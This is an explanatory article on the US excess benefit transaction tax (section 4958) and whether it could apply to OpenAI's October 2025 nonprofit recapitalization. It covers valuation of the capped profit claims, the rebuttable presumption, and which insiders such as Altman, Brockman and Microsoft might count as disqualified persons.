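# Excess benefit transaction rules (section 4958) and OpenAI's nonprofit restructuring

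## What does section 4958 tax, and how was OpenAI restructured?

Section 4958 of the US Internal Revenue Code taxes insiders who get more from a public charity than they give it in return. Under the code, such a deal is an "excess benefit transaction". For example, a hospital might sell its president a house for half its value, or a museum might pay its director far more than the job is worth. The insider, not the charity, owes the tax, and the charity may well keep its exemption from income tax.

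OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity, OpenAI, Inc. ("the nonprofit"), which still controls the business. In October 2025 that business became a stock company called OpenAI Group, in which the nonprofit holds about 26 percent. As part of the change, the nonprofit gave up a claim to all profits above a certain level in exchange for shares, while employees and investors exchanged their limited profit claims for shares with no limit on returns. Critics dispute the price the nonprofit received. If it received too little, and if any of those employees or investors were insiders of the charity, section 4958 could apply.

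### Why Congress created the tax

The ban on enriching insiders is much older than the tax. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026), traces it to the Payne-Aldrich Act of 1909. The current ban, in section 501(c)(3), allows "no part of the net earnings" of a charity to go to private individuals with an interest in it. But until 1996 the main sanction available to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was to revoke the charity's exemption. Revocation hurts the charity and the people it serves, lets the insider keep the money, and is out of proportion to one inflated salary.

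In 1993 the commissioner of internal revenue told a House subcommittee that the agency needed a penalty less severe than revoking an organization's tax exemption. Congress created one, the section 4958 tax, in the Taxpayer Bill of Rights 2, modeling it on the taxes it had placed on private foundations in 1969. Lawyers still call these penalties "intermediate sanctions". The IRS notes in *Excise tax on excess benefit transactions* that section 4958 did not change the standards for exemption, and that the agency can pursue the tax, revocation or both.

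### The test, step by step

The tax under section 4958 of the Internal Revenue Code covers deals by public charities, social welfare groups exempt under section 501(c)(4), and certain nonprofit health insurers exempt under section 501(c)(29). It also covers any organization that had one of these statuses at some point in the five years before the deal. A charity therefore cannot avoid the tax by giving up its exemption just before selling an asset to its chairman below market value.

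The other party to the transaction must be a disqualified person, meaning someone who was in a position to exercise substantial influence over the charity at any time in the five years before the transaction. Voting directors, chief executives and finance chiefs qualify because of their powers. Close relatives of a disqualified person, including siblings, also qualify, as does any corporation in which disqualified persons together hold more than 35 percent of the votes, or any partnership in which they hold more than 35 percent of the profits. For anyone else, it depends on the facts.

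A benefit must also pass from the charity to that person, "directly or indirectly". Indirect benefits matter for OpenAI because companies the nonprofit controlled held nearly everything of value. On its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, the nonprofit reported one employee and total assets of $14.7 million. Ten months later, OpenAI valued the nonprofit's stake in the business at about $130 billion.

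Finally, the charity must have received less than it gave. Property is valued at fair market value, the price that a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on if both were informed and neither had to make the deal. Work is valued at reasonable pay, and under the statute a benefit counts as pay only if the charity clearly indicated at the time that it meant it as pay. An executive who spent the charity's money on personal purchases therefore cannot relabel it as salary when the IRS later investigates.

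Because the tax is a percentage of the difference between two values, a dispute over a large property deal tends to become a dispute over appraisals. The Congressional Research Service cites *Caracci v. Commissioner*, in which a federal appeals court accepted the taxpayers' valuation in 2006. Under that valuation there was no excess benefit, so they did not owe the tax.

### What the insider pays

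If a director pays $6 million for a charity's $10 million building, the excess benefit is $4 million. The director owes a first tax of 25 percent of that amount, or $1 million. If the director does not correct the deal in time, a second tax of 200 percent adds $8 million. The correction period runs from the date of the deal until the IRS mails a notice of deficiency for the first tax or assesses that tax, whichever happens first.

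Both taxes go to the Treasury. The charity gets its money back through correction, which means undoing the excess benefit and leaving the charity no worse off than if the insider had acted under "the highest fiduciary standards". In the example, the director would pay the charity $4 million plus interest. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires payment in cash or its equivalent, not a promissory note. If the charity agrees, the director can return the building instead, but gets credit only for its value on the day of the sale or the day of return, whichever is lower.

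Section 4961 lifts the second tax if the insider corrects the deal within a set period. The IRS may also forgive the first tax if the insider had reasonable cause, did not willfully neglect the rules, and has corrected the deal.

The people who approved the sale face a much lighter penalty. An officer, director or trustee who takes part knowing that the deal is an excess benefit transaction owes 10 percent of the excess, unless the participation was not willful and had a reasonable cause. Ten percent of $4 million is $400,000, but the statute caps the managers' tax at $20,000 per transaction. Any excess above $200,000 hits that cap, so the tax is almost no deterrent to managers in a deal worth billions. Written advice from a lawyer, an accountant or an independent valuation expert can also protect a manager from being found to have participated knowingly. The cap does not apply to the buyer's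 tax, and a director who both approves a deal and profits from it can owe both taxes. The Internal Revenue Code's *Taxes on Excess Benefit Transactions*, in a copy updated in April 2026, has the same figures.

### The rebuttable presumption

A charity's board can do a good deal to settle the question of value in advance. Treasury Regulation 53.4958-6 creates a presumption that a salary is reasonable, or that property changed hands at fair market value, if three conditions hold:

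1. A board or committee made up entirely of people without a conflict of interest approves the terms beforehand.
2. Before deciding, it obtains and relies on appropriate data about comparable pay or value.
3. It documents the basis for its decision at the time, which in practice means by its next meeting or within 60 days of the final action, whichever is later.

The first condition defines conflicts of interest broadly. Directors have a conflict if they or their relatives stand to gain from the deal as disqualified persons. They also have one if they work under someone who stands to gain, if such a person approves their pay, or if the deal affects a material financial interest of theirs. Mutual favors also create a conflict. A conflicted director may attend the meeting to answer questions but must leave before the debate and the vote.

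What counts as appropriate data depends on the transaction. For property, the regulation gives independent appraisals and offers from open bidding as examples. For pay, it describes a university that sets its president's salary at 600 units after consulting a national survey with a range of 100 to 700. The survey isn't appropriate data because it groups all universities together. A salary of 275 units passes when the survey shows that similar universities in the same area pay between 200 and 300.

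The IRS can still overcome the presumption, but only with enough contrary evidence to undermine the data the board relied on. For a fixed payment, that evidence must generally concern facts that existed when the parties signed the contract. If directors without conflicts had relied on an independent appraisal to sell the building for $6 million, the IRS would have to show what was wrong with the appraisal, and a property boom two years later would not help its case. If a board misses one of the conditions, the deal may still be fair, but the two sides must argue about value without the presumption.

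### Private inurement and private benefit

The tax builds on two older prohibitions, which people often confuse. Private inurement occurs when a charity's income or assets pass to its insiders. In principle, any amount disqualifies the charity from exemption, although the Congressional Research Service found a few cases in which the IRS was more lenient. Private benefit covers gains to anyone, insider or not, so in the IRS's words, "all inurement is private benefit, but not all private benefit is inurement". The law allows private benefit that is incidental to the charitable work, such as a paper company's profit from selling paper to a charity.

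The Tax Court found inurement when a psychiatric hospital sold itself to its own board members for well under fair market value. In *United Cancer Council v. Commissioner*, the appeals court held that signing a contract unfavorable to the charity did not make the other party an insider. In *American Campaign Academy v. Commissioner*, the Tax Court denied exemption to an organization because it served the members and entities of one political party. The court did not need to find that any insider had profited.

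Section 4958 follows the inurement side of this distinction. If a charity sells too cheaply to an investor with no substantial influence over it, the charity may have conferred a forbidden private benefit and could lose its exemption, but the investor owes no tax under section 4958, however large the discount. Showing that OpenAI's nonprofit got too little would therefore not be enough to show that anyone owes the tax.

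### Public charity or private foundation

All of this assumes that the nonprofit is a public charity, because section 4958 excludes private foundations. A private foundation is a charity that gets its money from a few sources, typically a family or a company. The law treats every section 501(c)(3) organization as a private foundation until the organization shows otherwise. Section 4941 taxes private foundations' self-dealing, in most cases regardless of the price.

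If a private foundation sold the $10 million building to a director at full price, the sale would still be self-dealing. The first tax is 10 percent of the "amount involved", which is generally the greater of what each side gave, so the director would owe $1 million whether the price was $10 million or $6 million. Leaving the deal in place would add a tax of 200 percent of that amount, or $20 million. Reasonable pay for personal services and some other transactions are exempt, but the general rule is close to a flat ban. If this rule had governed the nonprofit in October 2025, an exchange with an insider might have violated it even on fair terms.

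Since the restructuring, OpenAI's nonprofit has called itself the OpenAI Foundation. The tax scholar Ellen Aprill argues in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that it still qualifies as a public charity, though the new name can be confusing and some commentators speculated that it had become a private foundation. The Chronicle of Philanthropy also describes it as a public charity in *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, and notes that it is therefore exempt from the rule that private foundations must pay out 5 percent a year.

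The nonprofit's 2024 return supports Aprill's conclusion for that year. A charity passes the usual test if at least a third of its support over five years comes from the public. OpenAI reported $7.69 million in public support out of $8.87 million in total, or 86.75 percent. Total support includes dividends but not the value of a charity's assets or gains from selling shares, so a stake worth billions doesn't affect the result unless it pays dividends. On these totals, about $14 million more in dividends would have pushed the public share below a third, and the nonprofit would have had to rely on a looser test with a 10 percent floor. Nearly all of the public support came in 2020 and 2023, and gifts in 2024 totaled $4,433. Aprill's conclusion looks sound for the period of the restructuring, but the nonprofit must continue to qualify for the status.

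On the same return, the nonprofit answered "No" when asked whether it had engaged in an excess benefit transaction. Sam Altman, its president and the chief executive of OpenAI, signed the return in November 2025, but the year it covers ended ten months before the exchange of shares.

### From charity to stock company

OpenAI's founders expected donations to pay for their research, but by 2018 the board had decided that donations would not cover it. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, the company's lawyers blame the cost of computing power. They say GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, required more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier.

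In 2019 the board set up a for-profit arm with a cap on the profit that investors and employees could take out. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024) describes the structure. The nonprofit's board controlled a partnership, OpenAI LP, through a general partner that the nonprofit owned. Investors accepted the profit cap and agreed that the charity's purposes would govern the business. Microsoft became a minority owner of a company one level below the partnership. In its operating agreement, that company advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

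*What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, from the AI publication Transformer, puts the profit cap at 100 times the original holding. An investor with a $10 million holding could therefore receive up to $1 billion, and any profit beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit also had a capped stake, which it received in 2019 in return for assets it moved into the new arm. OpenAI maintains that an independent valuation supported the terms of that transfer.

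The arrangement lasted six years. In November 2023 the board removed Altman and then took him back. News broke in September 2024 that he planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business, and OpenAI announced a restructuring in December. OpenAI said it was restructuring to secure funding. Many potential investors had turned it down because they wanted ordinary shares, and those who did invest had made their money conditional on a change of structure.

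In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), legal scholars, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to oppose the planned transfer of control from a charity to a for-profit enterprise. On May 5, 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI dropped the transfer and said the nonprofit would stay in control. It kept the rest of the plan, under which the business would become a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated mission alongside shareholders' interests) and the nonprofit would trade its old profit interests for stock.

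OpenAI completed this recapitalization on October 28, 2025, after the two attorneys general obtained conditions and agreed not to oppose it. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit owned 26 percent of OpenAI Group at closing, Microsoft owned roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors owned 47 percent. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), board chair Bret Taylor valued the nonprofit's share at about $130 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. The recapitalization removed the profit caps, and all shareholders now gain or lose in proportion to their holdings.

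The nonprofit also received a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI did not disclose at the time how many shares that would be. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the nonprofit held rights to shares valued at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, in addition to $140.2 billion in equity.

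The other is the Class N stock, which is separate from the 26 percent. It gives the nonprofit the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, as well as the power to remove them. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), who belong to a coalition critical of the deal, point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the nonprofit could sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board. OpenAI has since filed initial paperwork to go public, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain (2026) called on the company to confirm that the nonprofit would keep these powers after a listing.

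According to OpenAI, the nonprofit's board received advice from independent financial advisers on the recapitalization and approved it unanimously. Such steps can help a nonprofit qualify for the rebuttable presumption. Whether they were enough depends on what the directors stood to gain, what valuation data they had, and what they wrote down.

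## Did the nonprofit receive fair value for what it gave up?

Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the nonprofit's latest tax filing. The nonprofit's reported assets grew from about $14 million at the start of 2025 to about $167 billion in shares and rights to shares at the end, more than any other American charity has. The $14 million leaves out almost all of the large claim on OpenAI's future profits that the nonprofit already had when the year began. Whether the nonprofit received fair value depends on what that claim and the powers that came with it were worth in October 2025.

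### What the nonprofit exchanged

The nonprofit gave up its capped profit stake from 2019 and its claim to the residual, meaning all profit above the caps. OpenAI's lawyers described these two claims as the nonprofit's principal charitable assets. In return, the nonprofit received ordinary shares and the warrant. The shares would have some value in almost any scenario, whereas the residual would have paid nothing unless the business did extremely well, in which case it would have paid most of the profit.

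The nonprofit also went from full control of the old business, where the mission came before profit, to control through the Class N stock. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI Group also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or, in most cases, create other shares that vote on directors. The company's directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, but otherwise they must weigh it alongside the interests of shareholders and others.

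The technology is harder to classify. OpenAI's goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. According to Not For Private Gain, any AGI would have belonged to the nonprofit under the old structure. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued based on OpenAI's May 2025 letter that the nonprofit would be left with only a license, much like a commercial partner's. The final terms are better, because OpenAI Group must give the nonprofit reasonable access to its research, models and staff free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. But this is still only a right to use the technology, and Not For Private Gain lists governance of AGI among the nonprofit's losses.

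### The figures so far

The first widely circulated figure was about $37.5 billion, in late 2024. Investors then valued OpenAI at $157 billion, and the company still planned to end the nonprofit's control. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reported that even valuation experts could not tell whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion, because OpenAI had not disclosed exactly what it owned.

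On February 10, 2025, investors led by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor, offered much more. Musk's lawyer, Toberoff (2025), proposed in *Letter of Intent* to buy all of the nonprofit's assets for $97.375 billion in cash, about 62 percent of the $157 billion valuation. The offer was nonbinding and based on a "limited review" of OpenAI's finances, and the buyers could withdraw if they disliked what a closer review found. OpenAI's lawyers dismissed it as a rival's attempt to disrupt fundraising, and said it was irrelevant anyway because the nonprofit was not giving up control. A competitor's conditional offer for all the assets, including control, is weak evidence of what the profit claims alone were worth, but it does make $37.5 billion look low as a price for everything the offer covered.

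Bloomberg's *OpenAI Realignment to Give Nonprofit Over $100 Billion Stake* (2025) reported in September that OpenAI had promised the nonprofit at least $100 billion in equity. At closing in October, the company valued the stake at about $130 billion. The tax filing listed the shares at $140.2 billion as of December 31, plus $26.8 billion in rights to further shares not included in the 26 percent stake.

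Most of this growth came from the rise in OpenAI's valuation. The $37.5 billion was about 24 percent of a $157 billion company, and the $130 billion was 26 percent of a $500 billion one. The larger improvement over the 2024 plan is that the nonprofit kept control.

The $26.8 billion probably refers to the warrant. If so, whoever valued the warrant must have considered a tenfold rise in the share price a real possibility. The residual claim that the nonprofit gave up would have been most valuable in that same outcome.

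### Why a large stake can still be a bad price

An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose investors and employees can together receive at most $1 trillion, and everything above that goes to the nonprofit. The company ends up worth $10 trillion with probability p, and $400 billion otherwise. The nonprofit's old claim pays $9 trillion in the good case and nothing in the other, so on average it is worth p × $9 trillion. A 26 percent stake pays $2.6 trillion in the good case and $104 billion in the other.

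| Chance of the $10 trillion outcome | Value of the old claim | Value of a 26 percent stake |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $900 billion | about $354 billion |
| about 1.6 percent | about $144 billion | about $144 billion |
| 1 percent | $90 billion | about $129 billion |

At 10 percent, the nonprofit loses more than half a trillion dollars by swapping, while at 1 percent it gains about $39 billion. The example leaves out control, the share rights, the discounting of distant profits, and the dilution of the 26 percent stake as the company issues more shares.

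Whether the nonprofit received fair value depends on how much of the company's value comes from the chance of extreme success, which can't be determined from the company's market value alone. If the imaginary company has about a 1 percent chance of the good outcome and the bad outcome is $400 billion, the company is worth roughly $500 billion today, the same as OpenAI at closing, and the swap favors the nonprofit. If the bad outcome is instead $200 billion and the chance of the good one is about 3 percent, the company is still worth about $500 billion, but the nonprofit's old claim is worth about $275 billion, more than twice the value of its new stake.

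### How large could the shortfall be?

In the best-known estimate, *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the nonprofit's loss above $250 billion, even if its new control rights are as strong as the old ones. He thinks there is a plausible case for more than $500 billion. He cites the financial columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the profit caps went up to only about $272 billion, and argues that most of OpenAI's potential profit is in scenarios where it makes more than $1 trillion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, once promoted the caps by writing that if the company succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value it created would go back to the world.

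Mowshowitz leaves the full calculation to others, but part of it is easy to check. If the company was worth $500 billion and outsiders could never receive more than $272 billion, the nonprofit's old claims were worth at least the remaining $228 billion. That is about $98 billion more than its shares were worth, and the share rights would close only part of the gap. For the shortfall to reach $250 billion, the old claims would have to be worth $380 billion, or 76 percent of the company. For it to reach $500 billion, they would have to be worth more than the whole company, which is possible only if investors were badly undervaluing OpenAI.

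The nonprofit's guaranteed minimum shrinks as the total of the caps rises, and it disappears if that total is $500 billion or more. Mowshowitz himself thinks Levine's figure for the total was too low, and OpenAI has raised more money since.

The nonprofit's tax filings also suggest a smaller loss. The nonprofit reported that it had no "controlled entities" as the tax code defines them. Rose Chan Loui, director of the nonprofit law program at UCLA, told Transformer that this probably meant it had a right to no more than half of future profits. OpenAI gave the same answer on the nonprofit's 2024 return. Half of a $500 billion company is $250 billion, so on this reading the shortfall was at most $120 billion. I would not rely much on that ceiling, because a right to profits only above the caps is hard to express as a percentage.

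The strongest argument that the price was fair is that the $500 billion valuation already assumed the recapitalization, since recent investors had made their funding conditional on a change of structure. If so, the old claims should be valued against a company that kept its caps and struggled to raise capital. If that company were worth $400 billion, then with Levine's $272 billion cap the nonprofit's guaranteed minimum would fall to $128 billion, almost exactly the value of the shares it received.

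Zvi Mowshowitz replies that OpenAI could have sold uncapped shares to new investors without lifting the caps on earlier ones. He also doubts that people who invested at a valuation below $200 billion would have asked for refunds once the company was worth $500 billion. The known refund terms partly support him, since OpenAI would have had to repay a $6.6 billion round with 9 percent interest, much less than a possible loss of $98 billion. But OpenAI also had to attract new investors, because it needed tens of billions of dollars for computing power.

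### What was control worth?

Before OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge, critics wanted it to pay the nonprofit separately for control. In a letter to California's attorney general, the consumer group Public Citizen (2024) noted that buyers normally pay a premium of 20 to 30 percent of a company's value for control. On a valuation of $150 billion, that came to at least $30 billion. The group also wanted compensation for the lost profit caps. Chan Loui and her UCLA colleague Jill Horwitz argued that the law required payment for everything of value the nonprofit lost, including control and the business's dedication to charitable purposes. Karen Blackistone, general counsel at an investment firm, told Transformer that no law required a separate payment for control.

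The nonprofit kept control in the final deal, so most of this argument is moot. Keeping control reduces what the nonprofit gave up, but it cannot count as payment because the nonprofit already had it. The argument still applies to the value of any control that became weaker, such as the old rule that the mission came before profit in every decision.

Critics disagree about how much control the nonprofit gave up. Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's co-president, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory" because it has never visibly imposed its values on the business. If he is right, that control was already worth little before the October 2025 deal, and the nonprofit lost little of it. Mowshowitz, though angry about the money, considers the new control provisions about as good as anyone could hope for in such a conversion.

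### The missing valuations

Professionals examined the price. Zeff (2025), in *Delaware attorney general reportedly hires a bank to evaluate OpenAI's restructuring plan*, reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had each hired investment banks and that Delaware was seeking its own evaluation of the nonprofit's equity. These reviews count in the deal's favor, but outsiders cannot check them. OpenAI has not published the independent valuation from 2019 or the financial advice its board received in 2025, and Delaware's adviser does not appear to have published its analysis. California's agreement contains no valuation figure and relies on OpenAI's assurance that the terms were fair.

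The most useful missing number is the total of the caps, broken down by investor. With that and the advisers' forecasts, an outside appraiser could at least test the range of estimates above.

### Caracci: a conversion in court

The IRS has challenged the price of a nonprofit's conversion before and lost. *Caracci v. Commissioner*, the first case to test section 4958, concerned a family's home nursing business in Mississippi. Joyce Caracci, a nurse, started the Sta-Home Health Agency in 1976 with her husband and a third person. It operated as a nonprofit, funded by Medicare, for about 20 years before the family converted it and its sister agencies into for-profit companies.

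The companies took over the nonprofits' assets and their debts. The IRS calculated that the assets were worth $18.5 million more than the debts, according to the Fifth Circuit's *Sta-Home Health Agcy v. CIR* (2006), and demanded more than $250 million in taxes from the family and the companies. In 2002 the Tax Court agreed that the family had received an excess benefit. But *Caracci and Valuation in a Tax Status Conversion* (2007) records that the court put the difference at only $5.1 million. The law firm Caplin & Drysdale observed in *The Tax Court Decides the Opening Skirmish* that the outcome depended on competing expert testimony.

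Four years later the Fifth Circuit threw out the taxes, holding that the Tax Court had chosen the wrong method to value the business and that the IRS had failed to prove its case. GiftLaw's *Michael T. Caracci et al. v. Commissioner* summarizes the criticism of the IRS's expert, who did not know the Mississippi home-care market and had spent two days in the state on the appraisal. The agencies had no profits and no equity. Miller & Chevalier's *Fifth Circuit Reverses Tax Court’s Valuation in Conversion of Exempt Organization* explains that the court found so many errors that it decided for the family instead of sending the case back for a new valuation.

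OpenAI is a very different business, and its funding rounds set a price for the company as a whole. But those rounds did not separately price the profits above the caps. The IRS would have to choose a method for valuing those profits and defend it against well-paid experts, and in *Caracci* the choice of method was one reason the government lost.

### Did the board's approval meet the standard?

The IRS's task would be even harder if the board had qualified for the rebuttable presumption. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Shows Complexity of Navigating Nonprofit Conversions* (2024), the law professor Darryll Jones advises charities in OpenAI's position to follow the presumption's rules as closely as possible. Courts consider process as well as price. Jones cites a Delaware case in which directors violated their duties because the process was unfair, even though shareholders sold their stock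 at a premium.

Jones, writing about the 2024 plan a year before the closing, was fairly optimistic. Most of OpenAI's directors were outsiders who would have no financial interest in the buyer, and the board had hired valuation experts. Altman, who was reportedly going to receive equity, would have to stay out of the decision except as a buyer.

The public evidence on the directors' independence is encouraging but incomplete. OpenAI counted eight of the nonprofit's nine directors as independent on its 2024 return, compared with four of eight in 2020. But the form's definition of independence differs from the regulation's test for conflicts, so a director could pass one and fail the other. The unanimous vote adds little because it doesn't show whether Altman took part. If he voted and had a conflict, approval by the full board would not qualify, although approval by a separate committee of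 directors without conflicts could.

An appraisal that valued the 26 percent stake at $130 billion would cover only what the nonprofit received. The board also needed a value for what the nonprofit gave up, including the profits above the caps, and a serious appraisal would have had to estimate the chances of extreme success. Musk's bid was one piece of market evidence, but a board that meant to keep control had good reason to give it little weight.

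The nonprofit had used such procedures before the recapitalization. In a 2020 filing, it said that an earlier license had been appraised and approved in compliance with section 4958. On its federal return for 2020, OpenAI reported that disinterested directors set executive pay using comparable data, and that contracts between the nonprofit and the new partnership had to be on arm's-length terms or terms better for the nonprofit. The amounts were far smaller than in the recapitalization, though. The nonprofit reported selling assets worth $208,690 to the partnership that year.

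The board's minutes and the advisers' reports should show whether it followed the same steps in 2025, but OpenAI has not released them. If the closing on October 28 counts as the final action, the board had until late December 2025, or its next meeting if that came later, to record the basis for its decision, and it cannot create that record now.

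## Did executives and other insiders receive an excess benefit?

Even if the IRS could prove that the nonprofit received $100 billion too little in October 2025, most of that sum would fall outside section 4958, which taxes only what reaches disqualified persons. If disqualified persons held 3 percent of the interests that gained from the deal, the excess benefit would be $3 billion. They would owe a first tax of $750 million, and a second tax of $6 billion if they did not correct the deal in time. The other $97 billion, gained by outside investors and ordinary employees, would raise only the question of private benefit.

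These numbers are hypothetical, but 3 percent is a realistic share. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in 2026 to a stake that works out to about 3.5 percent of the company. Counting Microsoft as a disqualified person too would multiply the taxable amount.

### Who is a disqualified person at OpenAI?

Anyone who held a vote on the nonprofit's board between October 28, 2020 and the closing five years later is automatically a disqualified person. That includes Altman, as well as Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two co-founders who sat on the board until November 2023 and are listed as former directors on the nonprofit's 2024 return. Chris Clark, listed as treasurer on the same return, is also a disqualified person unless he can show that someone else had ultimate responsibility for the finances.

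Executives who ran the business without holding office at the nonprofit are harder to classify. The eCFR's *Definition of disqualified person* includes a regulatory example close to OpenAI's situation. A charity moves its only hospital into a joint venture with a for-profit company, and the venture hires a management firm to run the hospital. The firm is a disqualified person with respect to the charity because the charity's main asset is its share of the venture and its tax exemption depends on the venture's activities. By the same reasoning, a person with ultimate responsibility for running OpenAI's business could be a disqualified person without holding a title at the nonprofit. An engineer with no part in management decisions normally would not be one, however valuable their shares.

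In a 2024 article for ProMarket, the nonprofit law scholar Benjamin Leff concluded that Altman is a disqualified person because he is chief executive and sits on the board, and that Microsoft is not, because it is an investor that does not formally control the venture.

Leff's conclusion about Microsoft is less certain than he suggests. The regulation's test is substantial influence, which can fall well short of formal control, and under the IRS's *Disqualified person* guidance, being in a position to exercise that influence is enough. Companies can be disqualified persons too. In another of the regulation's examples, a contractor that runs a charity's bingo games and keeps part of the proceeds is a disqualified person because it controls the activity that produces its pay, and because the games bring in more than half of the charity's revenue.

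Microsoft had some influence. Before the recapitalization it was a major investor, reportedly received about 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue, and had the right of first refusal to supply computing power. Musk alleges that the board took Altman back in November 2023 under pressure from Microsoft. All of this falls within the five-year period, and the regulation's list of relevant facts is open-ended.

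But Microsoft does not fit the listed factors well. The regulation lists founders and large donors, but Microsoft did not found the nonprofit, and it put in its billions as a business investment. A share of revenue suggests influence when the recipient controls the activity that earns it, as the bingo contractor did. The right to supply computing power gave Microsoft bargaining strength, which is different from authority over OpenAI's budget. The board also dismissed Altman despite what Leff calls Microsoft's obvious objection. Leff is therefore probably right about Microsoft, but a contract that let Microsoft veto spending or fundraising could change the answer.

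A lot of money depends on this. If the other shareholders gained from a $100 billion shortfall in proportion to their holdings at closing, Microsoft's share of the gain would be about $36 billion, or 12 times the excess benefit in the example above.

### Altman's equity

Altman is the clearest disqualified person at OpenAI, but he seems to have gained very little from the exchange of shares. According to Transformer, news broke in September 2024 that he planned to take billions of dollars in equity as part of the restructuring. Board chair Bret Taylor then told the Associated Press that directors had discussed paying Altman in equity but had not discussed specific figures or made any decision (Beaty, 2024, *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure*). Altman reportedly took no equity when the deal closed a year later.

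Altman still had no direct equity in OpenAI by the fall of 2026, as he confirmed in a Vanity Fair interview described in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026). He has a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment in Y Combinator, the startup investor he once ran. He said that not taking equity was a mistake, because people distrust a chief executive who has none.

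If lifting the profit caps made Y Combinator's holding in OpenAI more valuable, Altman's part of the increase would arguably be an indirect benefit from the nonprofit, though probably too small to interest the IRS.

A stock market listing would provide better evidence than interviews, since a company going public must disclose what its directors and top executives own. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI had submitted its draft filing confidentially. Altman has ruled out a listing in 2026.

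### Brockman's stake

Brockman has much more at stake. On May 4, 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he testified that his holding was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had not personally invested any money (Newsday, 2026). OpenAI's valuation was then $852 billion.

Musk's lawyer asked why Brockman had not donated most of his OpenAI stake to the nonprofit. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026), the lawyer also questioned him about a 2017 journal entry that read, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman defended the stake as the product of "blood, sweat, and tears", according to askhoma's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*.

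Under section 4958, the IRS would compare the value of Brockman's stake with the value of his work, generally as of the contract date for a fixed grant. The lack of a cash investment does not by itself make the stake an excess benefit, because work counts as payment. The journal entry is largely irrelevant, because an insider can owe the tax without having meant to profit.

The date of the grant therefore matters a lot. The Slop News, a minor website, reports Brockman's testimony that the board granted him the stake in 2018 and that he did not take part in the vote. The trial transcript would be a better source. A 2018 grant would have come about four years before ChatGPT, when a claim on OpenAI's future profits might have been worth very little. If the grant was reasonable pay in 2018, the company's later success does not make it excessive.

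The recapitalization was a separate transaction with its own test. Assuming that Brockman's old interest was capped like other employees' interests, the benefit to measure is the difference in value between that interest and the uncapped shares he received for it. OpenAI has not published his cap. If it was $10 billion and he already held 3.5 percent of the company at closing, his new shares would have been worth about $17.5 billion and his old interest at most $10 billion, so at least $7.5 billion would need some other justification. If the cap was $100 billion, the deal gave him only the chance of gains beyond that level. An appraiser would have to value that chance, just as for the nonprofit's side of the exchange.

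Leff suggests comparing an insider's return with what an outsider could have received in the same transaction. Brockman might argue that he exchanged his interest on the same terms as venture investors who had bargained hard, but this equal treatment is poor evidence that the nonprofit got a fair price, because he and the investors all gained if it accepted too few shares.

### Does pay from OpenAI Group count?

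In 2024 the nonprofit's eight outside directors each received between $53,494 and $143,702 for about five hours of work a week. According to the return, related organizations, not the nonprofit, paid all of this, as well as Altman's $65,638 in reported pay and $48,036 in other compensation. If such payments did not count as benefits from the nonprofit, a charity could avoid the tax by paying its insiders through a subsidiary.

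The IRS's *Excise Taxes on Excess Benefit Transactions* (2002), the notice that introduced the final regulations, explains that benefits an insider receives from an entity the charity controls count as benefits from the charity. The insider's work for that entity also counts, so the IRS compares total pay from both organizations with total work for both.

Under Treasury Regulation 53.4958-4, a charity controls a corporation if it owns more than 50 percent of the stock "by vote or value". The nonprofit's 26 percent of OpenAI Group is too little to meet the value test, but it probably meets the vote test because its Class N stock elects every director, and tax law generally measures voting power by the power to elect the board. An executive's lawyer could object that a special class of shares with little economic value is not a majority of the stock, or point to other matters on which ordinary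 shareholders vote. That argument would be awkward for OpenAI, since Taylor said when he announced the recapitalization that the nonprofit "remains in control".

The move from a partnership to a stock company probably brought executive pay more clearly within the tax. Under the regulation, a nonprofit controls a partnership only if it owns more than half of the profits or capital, regardless of who manages it. The nonprofit ran the old partnership through a general partner, but reported on its tax returns that it had no controlled entities, under a definition with the same 50 percent thresholds. If that was correct, pay from the partnership may not have counted automatically as pay from the nonprofit, and the IRS would have needed another basis for the tax, such as showing that the partnership was merely passing along the nonprofit's money.

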